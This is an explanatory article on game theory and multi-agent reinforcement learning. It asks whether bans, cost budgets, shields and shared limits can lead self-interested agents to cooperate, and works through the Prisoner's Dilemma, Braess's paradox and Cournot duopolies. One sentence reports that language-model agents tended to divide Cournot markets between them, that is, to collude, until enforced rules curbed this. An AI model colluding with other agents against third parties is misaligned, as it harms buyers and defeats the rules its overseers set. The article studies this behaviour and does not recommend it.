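# Can safety constraints make agents with mixed incentives cooperate, and can this be done at scale?

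## What are mixed incentives, and what counts as a safety constraint?

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which several decision-makers, or players, have interests that are neither identical nor directly opposed. For example, two firms that fish the same lake both want the stock to survive, but each wants the larger catch. A safety constraint is a limit on an agent's actions, policy or expected harm that applies no matter how much reward the agent would gain by breaking it. Much of the work on such constraints aims to stop a single machine from doing damage, but some researchers now use them to get several self-interested learning agents to cooperate.

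The term "mixed-motive" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a passage quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), he uses it for the "ambivalence" of a player's relation to the other player, not for a player's uncertainty about what it wants. Such games are common. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the vast majority of games in a standard taxonomy of small games involve either common interest or mixed motives, and pure conflict is rare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says the same of real strategic interactions, and adds that AI agents that faithfully serve different users would inherit their users' mixture of shared and rival interests.

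### Three games

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff in every outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

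Defecting brings a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but when both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for the game. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to find out whether people would reach the equilibrium.

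If one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y, the first player's expected payoff from the table is 1 − x + 2y. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

The Stag Hunt has a similar setup but different incentives. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. Hunting stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both do it, and 0 to a hunter who does it alone.

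| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Cooperation is stable in this game, because if both players hunt stag, neither gains by switching. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. A hunter's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x), where x is the hunter's own chance of hunting stag and y is the other player's. This rises with x only if y is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. Skyrms says the players lack a measure of trust.

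Whether a constraint can eventually be lifted depends on the game. Suppose an authority in the Stag Hunt bans hunting hare until both players have learned to hunt stag, and then lifts the ban. Neither player has a reason to go back to hare. This is equilibrium selection, which means leading agents to one of several outcomes that would each be stable without further enforcement. A ban on defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs standing enforcement, because both players would defect as soon as the ban ended.

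The public goods game carries the Prisoner's Dilemma over to larger groups. Each of n players holds some money and may put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally, whoever paid in. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write player i's payoff as

$$r_i = \frac{f}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j I_j + c_i(1 - I_i),$$

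where c is a player's money and I is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who does not. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* uses four players and a factor of 2. A player who puts in a dollar then gets 50 cents of it back, so contributing loses money for the contributor while the group's total grows by a dollar. With a dollar each, four contributors end up with 2 dollars apiece and four non-contributors with 1. A lone free-rider among three contributors gets 2.50. The dilemma holds whenever f lies between 1 and n. Below 1 the pot shrinks and nobody should pay in. Above n each dollar returns more than a dollar to the person who gave it.

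Greed, the hope of exploiting a cooperator, and fear, the worry of being exploited, can each pull a player away from cooperation. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, sorts the classic two-player games by these motives. The Stag Hunt has only fear. Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each wants the other to stop, has only greed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The paper counts all three as social dilemmas, meaning mixed-motive games where individually attractive choices lead to an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation.

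Usage varies, though. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) first defines a dilemma as requiring a gain from defecting against cooperators, which excludes the Stag Hunt. It then gives a broader test, the price of anarchy, which is the highest achievable social welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. Any value above 1 indicates a dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma above scores 4/2 = 2, and the Stag Hunt scores 8/6, or about 1.33. The broader test suits the question of constraints better, since a bad equilibrium is worth escaping even if a good one exists.

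### Learning agents in Markov games

Real interactions involve more than one choice. A Markov game models them as a series of steps, with a set of possible states and a set of actions for each player. At each step, a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives each player's reward. Both depend on the current state and the players' joint actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A player's strategy is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the player observes.

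Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly to raise the agent's own expected return. When several agents learn independently, each applies such a method to its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment.

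In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of 1 − x + 2y in x is −1 everywhere, so every update lowers the agent's rate of cooperation. The benefit of 2 has no effect on the update because it appears only in the other agent's reward. In the Stag Hunt the slope is 4y − 3, which is negative at y = 1/2, so learners who start out choosing at random drift to hare. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second difficulty, that simultaneous learning makes every agent's environment shift while it learns, which often pushes agents into greedy behaviour and mutual defection.

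*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) brought these games into deep reinforcement learning. Its agents were independent Q-learners with small neural networks. In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, each worth 1, and can also fire a beam. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but two hits take it out of play for a while. After 40 million training steps, agents had learned to fire often when apples were scarce or hits removed the rival for long, and less when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and tabulated the average returns. When these returns formed a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma.

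Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, a hunting game where the hard skill is teamwork. More patient agents, with a higher γ, defected more readily in both games.

That last result is probably compatible with newer theory, although the two seem to conflict. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners cooperate, mainly that they value the future enough. In Gathering, patience favours aggression because firing the beam brings its reward later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise describes pairs of Q-learners that end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on their learning rate and discounting.

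Independent learners tend to defect, but the clearest exception is in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners whose strategies could respond to a partner's previous move. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, the same ratio as in the table above. When all agents learned at the same rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When learning rates varied between agents around the same average, it converged to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. The slow learners had kept reciprocating long enough to benefit from it. Because cooperation can emerge without a constraint, an experiment meant to show that a constraint produces cooperation needs an unconstrained comparison with the same learning settings.

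### Four forms of constraint

The simplest safety constraint forbids an action. In Gathering, agents have eight actions, one of which fires the beam. Forbidding that action leaves a restricted game with seven actions, in which agents can't remove each other.

A budget on expected cost is looser, since it tolerates some of the unwanted behaviour. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999. It covers one agent, and gives each action a cost c alongside its reward r. In the version in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent looks for the policy π that solves

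$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B.$$

Suppose each shot of the beam counts as 1 toward a budget B of 2 per episode. An agent that fires twice in every episode complies, and so does one that fires no shots in nine episodes and twenty in the tenth. The budget limits only the average, so meeting it in expectation does not make each action safe.

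A shield is a component between an agent's policy and its environment that blocks unsafe actions or makes them less likely. It can take the situation into account, unlike a flat prohibition. In a small grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava, on tiles where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. The shield computes in advance which moves are too risky in each position and masks them, both during and after training. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove impermissible options before the agent chooses, from post-shields, which check the chosen action and replace it with a safe one if necessary. Chatterji and Acar use a softer shield, which lowers the probability of an unsafe action in proportion to its risk.

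A shared constraint limits the agents' joint behaviour, so what one agent may do depends on what the others do. For example, two factories on a river might be allowed to discharge at most 10 tonnes of waste between them. If one discharges 7, the other may discharge at most 3. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) separates shared constraints from private ones, which depend only on an agent's own strategy. Games with shared constraints also need their own notion of stability, the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy while staying within the shared limit. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) calls this a constrained Nash equilibrium.

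All four differ from changing the reward. Suppose the designer of a Prisoner's Dilemma fines defection instead of forbidding it. With a fine of φ the slope of a player's payoff in x becomes φ − 1. A fine of 0.9 changes nothing about what either player should do, and a fine of 1.1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. The designer therefore has to know the stakes. If every payoff grows tenfold, the fine of 1.1 stops working, while a ban works as before. Altmann and colleagues found this kind of fragility in a method by which agents learn to reward one another: it produced cooperation under the original payoffs and lost it when the payoffs changed scale, although the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma. (Their own scheme, which pays agents according to differences in reward, did keep cooperation going.)

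Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their smallest example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of c sin x gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No value of c gives the right answer. They also object that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning. They grant that penalties may suit soft preferences.

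In practice, the two approaches overlap. A common way to solve a constrained problem is to train with a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. At any given step, the agent is therefore learning from a changed reward. *FAITH* (2026) accordingly groups such methods with penalties, as ways of enforcing safety inside the learning objective, and separates them from methods that enforce it on the executed action, such as shielding. The multiplier method is still a constraint because the designer fixes the limit and lets the penalty weight adjust, whereas a designer who sets a fine fixes its size and accepts whatever level of defection results.

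### Two meanings of "safe"

In ordinary use, a safe agent is one that avoids causing harm, and the lava shield and the beam budget are about safety in this sense. Chatterji and Acar define safe reinforcement learning more broadly, as learning the best policy that satisfies a set of formal specifications as far as possible. They state that the specifications need not concern harm. A specification may describe a social norm, or an equilibrium the designer would like the agents to play.

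Under this wider meaning, "cooperate" can itself be a safety rule. One of the shields that Chatterji and Acar built for the Stag Hunt forbids hunting hare. Another directs agents to hunt stag 60% of the time and hare 40%, and by that standard an agent that always hunts stag is less safe than one that mixes the two. The same experiments measure cooperation as the probability, averaged over time, that an agent's policy satisfies the no-hare rule, so one number measures both cooperation and safety under that rule. Raising that number with a shield shows that the agents can follow the rule, and perhaps that they benefit from following it, but it doesn't show that avoiding harm makes agents cooperative. Much of the claimed link between safety and cooperation depends on this wider meaning.

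How much defection a rule against harm would prevent by itself depends on the game. In Gathering, players defect by shooting each other, so banning injury also bans defection. In the public goods game, a free-rider keeps its own dollar and injures nobody in any ordinary sense, so a rule against harm allows free-riding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule may or may not forbid defection, because a designer can describe a defector as taking 2 from the other player or as declining to give 2, and the payoffs are 1 − x + 2y under both descriptions.

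## How can forbidding an action leave self-interested agents better off?

A ban can help each of several players because it also restricts the others. A lone decision-maker never gains from a ban, since it could always have chosen not to take the forbidden action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, giving up defection lowers a player's payoff by 1, and having the other player give it up raises that payoff by 2. Banning defection for both players therefore leaves each of them 1 better off.

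Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, turn this idea into a general model. They start from a game in which all players have the same set of actions, A. A restriction is a subset R of A, containing the actions that remain allowed. In the restricted game the players choose only from R, and every outcome that is still possible pays exactly what it paid before. Oesterle and Sharon score a restriction by its worst-equilibrium welfare,

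$$S(R)=\min_{a\in N(R)}\ \sum_i u_i(a),$$

where N(R) is the set of Nash equilibria of the restricted game and u_i(a) is player i's payoff in outcome a. They take the minimum because whoever sets the rules can't choose which equilibrium the players will reach. The sum covers the players and nobody else, and the minimum covers only pure equilibria, in which no player randomises. Both choices matter for the examples that follow.

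### Braess's paradox

The best-known example of a restriction that leaves agents better off comes from traffic. Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer, so closing it again makes every journey shorter. Each driver prefers the new road because it is a shortcut, but when they all take it, they crowd onto the same stretches. In a small simulated network in Oesterle (2024), *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, closing the shortcut reduced the average travel time from about 17 to about 15.

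Oesterle and Sharon compress the paradox into a game for two players with three actions, where b plays the part of the shortcut.

| | Other plays a | Other plays c | Other plays b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **c** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **b** | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does best by choosing b whatever the other does, getting 5 against a or c and 1 against b. So both choose b and get 1 each. If an authority forbids b, only a and c remain, and the players get 2 each when they choose differently and nothing when they choose the same. Both outcomes in which one player chooses a and the other chooses c are now equilibria. The players' total welfare in the worst equilibrium rises from 2 to 4.

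This result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. Suppose each player tosses a coin to choose between a and c. They choose differently half the time and so get 1 each on average, the same as before the ban. Both actions give the same expected payoff against a partner who tosses a coin, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The welfare of the worst equilibrium is therefore still 2 when mixed equilibria are included.

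Learning agents would probably avoid that outcome, though not in every case. If the players choose a with probabilities x and y, the first player's expected payoff is 2x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y, whose slope in x is 2 − 4y. When two gradient learners start with slightly different policies, the difference grows until one settles on a and the other on c. Two copies of the same learner that start from the same policy and receive identical updates both converge to the coin toss. In practice, noise in training would usually separate them. Still, the ban replaces a social dilemma with a coordination problem that the players must solve themselves.

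*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) describes the same leftover problem in public policy. A ban on buses with combustion engines may leave transit authorities and their suppliers unsure which technology to adopt next. The paper therefore favors replacing the old standard with a specific new one, so that everyone knows which technology to adopt.

### Who is in the sum?

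In a Cournot duopoly, two firms compete by choosing how much of the same good to produce. In Oesterle and Sharon's version the price is 120 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. With outputs q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

$$q_1(120-q_1-q_2-12)=q_1(108-q_1-q_2),$$

which is highest at q₁ = 54 − q₂/2. When both firms choose their output in this way, they make 36 units each, the price is 48, and each earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

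With output capped at 27 units per firm, a firm whose rival makes 27 would like to make 40.5, so it produces the full 27. The price rises to 66 and each firm earns 27 × 54 = 1,458.

The rule can be milder than a cap. Oesterle and Sharon calculate that forbidding outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108, is enough. If its rival produces 27, a firm that jumps over the forbidden band to 54 earns 1,458, the same as it earns at 27. But if 54 itself is legal, Oesterle and Sharon's formula for the tied case gives a second equilibrium, with one firm at 54 and the other at 27. The two firms then earn 2,187 together, less than the 2,592 they earned with no rule. The band has to reach slightly past 54 to exclude this equilibrium.

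So far only the firms' profits have counted, but buyers lose when the price rises from 48 to 66. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, which is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output. The table adds an opposite rule, which requires each firm to make at least 40 units.

| Rule | Output per firm | Price | Both firms' profit | Consumer surplus | Firms and consumers |
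|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| At most 27 | 27 | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| At least 40 | 40 | 40 | 2,240 | 3,200 | 5,440 |

The cap raises the firms' combined profit by 324 but leaves consumers 1,134 worse off. It results in a total output of 54, the same amount a single monopolist would choose. The minimum of 40 raises the combined total for firms and consumers but lowers the firms' combined profit.

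The cooperation that the cap produces is a cartel. The OECD's *Recommendation concerning Effective Action against Hard Core Cartels* (2019) covers competitors who restrict supply, and the OECD ranks such cartels as the worst violations of competition law. The 1998 text that it replaced, which the US Department of Justice reproduces, lists agreements to "establish output restrictions or quotas". An authority that imposes the cap is not party to such an agreement, but buyers pay 66 whether the cap comes from an authority or an agreement. *Changing the Game* describes a real case of a harmful ban, in which Intel required the computer maker HP to buy at least 95% of the processors for its business desktops from Intel. This almost eliminated HP's option of buying from Intel's rival AMD.

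Restrictions can also work against collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), enforced rules reduced language-model agents' tendency to divide Cournot markets between them, and worked better than a prohibition in the prompt. The same mathematics describes restrictions that raise the agents' payoffs and restrictions that prevent collusion. Anyone who claims that a constraint produced cooperation therefore needs to name the group whose payoffs rose and check who else the outcome affects.

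### What a restriction can and can't achieve

A restriction can raise the worst-equilibrium welfare only if it removes the worst equilibrium. Suppose it leaves in place every action that the players use in that equilibrium. No player could gain by switching actions in the original game, and the restriction adds no alternatives and changes no payoffs, so the old outcome is still an equilibrium. The worst-equilibrium welfare is therefore no higher than before. If several equilibria tie for worst, the restriction has to remove all of them. Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm for finding restrictions uses this fact to skip candidates that can't help.

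A ban can't raise the best attainable welfare, which is the highest total payoff across all outcomes, because it only removes outcomes. In the Braess game, banning b lowers the highest total from 5, reached when only one player takes b, to 4. A restriction can help only by bringing the total the players actually reach closer to the highest total. The ratio of the highest total to the total they reach, called the price of anarchy, is 5/2 in the Braess game before the ban. In a game where this ratio is 1, the players already reach the highest total, so a restriction can't improve welfare.

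Removing the worst equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient to leave the players better off, because they may end up with a worse outcome. The following game adapts an example from Oesterle, changing the payoffs for a so that only one equilibrium exists.

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

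Neither player chooses a, because b gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Each player also prefers c to b whatever the other does, so both play c and get 4 each. If an authority forbids c, both play b and get 2 each. The ban removes the only equilibrium and lowers the players' total welfare from 8 to 4.

A designer could easily make this mistake, because c looks like defection near the equilibrium, where both players choose c. If one player switched to b, they would lose 1 and the other would gain 2, which is the trade that cooperation offers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But when both players choose b, a player who switches to c raises their own payoff from 2 to 6 and the other's from 2 to 3. A designer who has only observed the agents' usual behaviour has no data on this case.

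Forbidding a has no effect, because neither player would have used it. Forbidding b is worse than forbidding c in one respect, because it makes (a, a) an equilibrium. Both players get nothing there, and a player who switched to c would still get 0. A restriction can also leave a game with no pure equilibrium, and then the score S(R) is undefined. Oesterle and Sharon assume in their proofs that this doesn't happen.

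### When does a ban simply dictate the outcome?

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues give a basic example of a ban that moves players to a better equilibrium, in which an authority forbids defection in a two-action Prisoner's Dilemma. The example formally qualifies, but it leaves each player with only one action. Bans like this could produce any outcome in the payoff table, including one where the first player cooperates and the second defects. For this reason, Oesterle considers restrictions inappropriate for two-player games with two actions.

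The objection is a good one, and it also applies to experiments. If a shield forbids defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the agents then cooperate, the experiment has tested only the shield, not whether the constraint gives the agents a reason to cooperate.

A ban is more informative when it leaves agents a real choice. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) adds a third action, called Painful, to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

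| | Other cooperates | Other plays Painful | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still each player's best action whatever the other does. If it is forbidden, only Cooperate and Painful remain, and cooperating gives a higher payoff whichever of the two the other player chooses (3 rather than 0, or 0.1 rather than 0), so the players cooperate out of self-interest.

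Deng and Conitzer's players also need no authority to impose the ban. They take turns giving up actions permanently, and either can stop the process and start the game. Suppose the first player gives up defection. If the second player keeps defection and uses it, the first player's best reply is Painful, which leaves both with 0.5. This threat makes it safe for the first player to disarm, because the second player does better by giving up defection too and getting 3. In the ordinary two-action game, a player who had given up defection could only cooperate. The other would keep defection and get 4, so neither player goes first.

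Limiting the probability of an action, rather than forbidding it outright, avoids the problem even when each player has only two actions. Suppose the players take turns lowering a ceiling on their own chance of defecting, and a random draw after each step decides whether the game begins. Neither player knows whether a step will be the last, so each has a reason to keep lowering its ceiling in the hope that the other will too. Suppose also that each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Under Deng and Conitzer's conditions, each player can then halve its ceiling at every turn if the chance of the game starting after each step is at most one third. As that chance approaches zero, both players' expected payoffs approach 3.

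Setting separate rules for each player is open to the same objection as banning defection. An authority with this power can allow each player exactly one action and so choose any outcome. In the Braess game, it could reach the highest total payoff, 5, by making one player take a and the other b. The player taking a would then get 0, less than the 1 it got with no rules.

Helping players is harder when the rules must be identical for everyone, because the authority can't assign roles. But identical rules also work when the authority can't tell the players apart. They can't secure some good outcomes. In the game where banning c does harm, the highest total is 9, with one player choosing b and the other c. No identical rule raises the worst-equilibrium welfare above 8. Forbidding c to the first player alone raises it to 9, because that player then chooses b and the other chooses c, giving them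 3 and 6. Oesterle and Sharon accept that uniform restrictions are unlikely to be enough where the best outcome needs players to act differently. Identical rules can also burden players unequally. For example, a cap of 27 units doesn't restrict a small firm that would never make more than 20.

### Bans that every player would want

Worst-equilibrium welfare is a sum of payoffs, so it can rise while one agent loses. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken whose payoffs include −9 each if both players dare and crash, 3 each if both swerve, and, if only one dares, 5 for that player and 1 for the other. A ban on daring prevents crashes and gives each player 3, but a player who expected to be the only one to dare would get 3 instead of 5. Both players may expect to be that one, which makes agreement harder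 than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone expects mutual defection without a deal and knows that mutual cooperation is better.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however the players would have played the original. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) look for such changes because they regard the problem of predicting which equilibrium players would reach as probably unsolvable. They assume that players ignore any action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the labels of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

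Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, apply the idea to promises not to take certain actions. A variation on one of their examples, a dispute between two countries over a seaway, shows how a ban can qualify. Suppose each country sends either warships or coastguard vessels, and also decides whether to press its claim or give way. If only one country sends warships, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both send warships, they play the game of Chicken above, where pressing the claim corresponds to daring. If both send coastguard vessels, they play the same game with 1 added to every payoff.

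Each country does better by sending warships whatever its rival does, so both send them. A ban on warships adds 1 to each country's payoff without changing the contest over who gives way, so even the country that expects to lose the dispute prefers the ban. Such bans can be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so the problem is believed to have no fast general solution.

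### Can the authority lift the ban?

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium under any ban that still allows its actions. But an equilibrium under a ban may not last once the ban is lifted, because players may have accepted it only because their best alternative was forbidden. One can test this by calculating what a player would gain by being the first to deviate after the ban ends.

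| Game and ban | Payoff under the ban | Best payoff from deviating alone afterwards | What the ban provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no hare | 4 | 3 | Equilibrium selection |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no defection | 2 | 3 | Standing enforcement |
| Braess game, no b | 2 | 5 | Standing enforcement |
| Cournot duopoly, cap of 27 | 1,458 | 1,640 | Standing enforcement |

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues explain why players in a Stag Hunt might need a ban to reach the better equilibrium. They assume status-quo inertia, meaning that players stay in an old equilibrium as long as it remains one. A lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter gets 3, so two hare hunters would ignore any bonus of less than 3 for hunting stag. A ban on hunting hare makes them switch at once, and by the same assumption they keep hunting stag after it ends. The researchers assume this inertia rather than demonstrate it,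 and they offer their historical cases only as illustrations.

For learning agents, a temporary ban works only if it changes their policies. If a shield overrides each attempt to hunt hare but the agents' policies still choose hare half the time, both agents will gradually return to hunting hare once the shield is gone.

Sometimes an authority only needs to direct a few players temporarily. *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (2015) covers a class of games in which an authority can fix the strategies of some players, wait for the others to settle into an equilibrium, and then release everyone. Total welfare can only rise after the release. However, finding the smallest group the authority must direct to guarantee a given level of welfare is NP-hard.

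The authority can't lift the ban in this way in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning doesn't remove the temptation to defect, and an agent that has learned the payoffs well will defect sooner once the ban is lifted. The authority has to keep the ban for as long as it wants cooperation, unless something else changes the incentives, such as payments or the prospect of meeting again.

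## What happens when a limit applies to the group as a whole?

A ban restricts each player separately, whereas a shared constraint, such as the 10-tonne limit on the two factories' combined waste, restricts only what the players do together. A shared constraint can secure a good total without determining how the players divide it.

Let C be the set of joint actions that respect the limit. A joint action x in C is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

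$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \quad\text{for every } x_i' \text{ such that } (x_i', x_{-i}) \in C,$$

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the inequality has to hold for every alternative action, including those outside C. The generalized version ignores any switch that would break the limit, so a shared constraint can make an outcome stable that wasn't stable before.

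The economist Gérard Debreu introduced games of this kind in 1952, in a version where each player may face a different constraint. In 1965, J. B. Rosen studied the case in which all players face the same constraint. Engineers have since applied the idea to radio systems, power grids and pollution quotas, according to *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Ba and Pang, 2018).

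### A joint cap on two firms

In the Cournot duopoly above, the first firm earns q₁(108 − q₁ − q₂). With no rule, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. Suppose an authority caps the firms' total output at 54, instead of capping each firm at 27.

If the second firm makes q₂ units, the first may make at most 54 − q₂. Without the limit it would make 54 − q₂/2, which is at least as much, so it makes the full 54 − q₂. The same is true of the second firm. Every split of the 54 units, from (54, 0) to (0, 54), is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium. The price is 66 at every split, so each firm earns 54 per unit and the two together earn 2,916. The last two columns are explained below.

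| Split | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | First firm's shadow price | Second firm's shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54, 0 | 2,916 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| 40, 14 | 2,160 | 756 | 14 | 40 |
| 30, 24 | 1,620 | 1,296 | 24 | 30 |
| 27, 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 | 27 | 27 |

The firms' total profit in the worst equilibrium is as high under the joint cap as under the separate caps. But a firm that ends up with fewer than 24 units earns less than it did with no rule. Someone who computed only one equilibrium and found (27, 27) would miss this. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021), in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, argue that one needs the whole set of equilibria to know how rational players might behave, and note that most methods find only one.

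The definition also doesn't specify how the firms reach a split. If both choose 40 at the same time, they make 80 units, and the theory doesn't cover what happens next. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual answers (agreements, self-restraint and outside enforcement) and then sets the problem aside. In a real market, the firm that moved first would probably get the larger share.

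### Shadow prices and the equivalent tax

A firm's shadow price is the extra profit per unit it would gain if the cap were loosened slightly and its rival's output stayed the same. The first firm's profit rises at a rate of 108 − 2q₁ − q₂ per extra unit of its own output, which equals 54 − q₁ when total output is 54. The shadow price is therefore 27 for both firms at (27, 27), but at (40, 14) it is 14 for the first firm and 40 for the second. The smaller firm gains more from an extra unit because the resulting fall in price affects fewer of its sales.

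The authority could lift the cap if all the shadow prices were zero, because no firm would then want to produce more. In the duopoly, the two shadow prices always add up to 54, so at least one firm wants to exceed the cap.

A tax can replace the cap. If both firms pay a tax of 27 per unit, the first firm earns q₁(81 − q₁ − q₂) and its best output is (81 − q₂)/2. The only equilibrium is then (27, 27), although both firms are free to produce as much as they like. Taxing the first firm 14 per unit and the second 40 makes (40, 14) the only equilibrium. Each way of dividing the cap between the firms corresponds to a pair of tax rates.

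The cap and the tax differ in who gets the money. After paying the tax, each firm keeps 729, well below the 1,296 it earned with no rule, and the authority collects 1,458. To leave the firms as well off as under the cap, the authority has to pay each of them 729. This amount has to be fixed, because a firm that received half of the tax revenue would get back half of its own tax. The effective tax would then fall to 13.5, and each firm would make 31.5 units.

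A tax also has to change with the stakes, like the fine on defection discussed earlier. If buyers become willing to pay 30 more per unit, the authority has to raise the tax from 27 to 57 to hold output at 54. It could find the new rate by trial, adjusting the tax the way a Lagrange multiplier is adjusted during training. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning*, build this adjustment into the game as a fictitious player. This player chooses a price λ of at least zero and receives λ(q₁ + q₂ − 54), and each firm pays that same amount. The enlarged game has no cap, and at its equilibrium the firms produce the same outputs as at the capped game's equilibrium with equal shadow prices.

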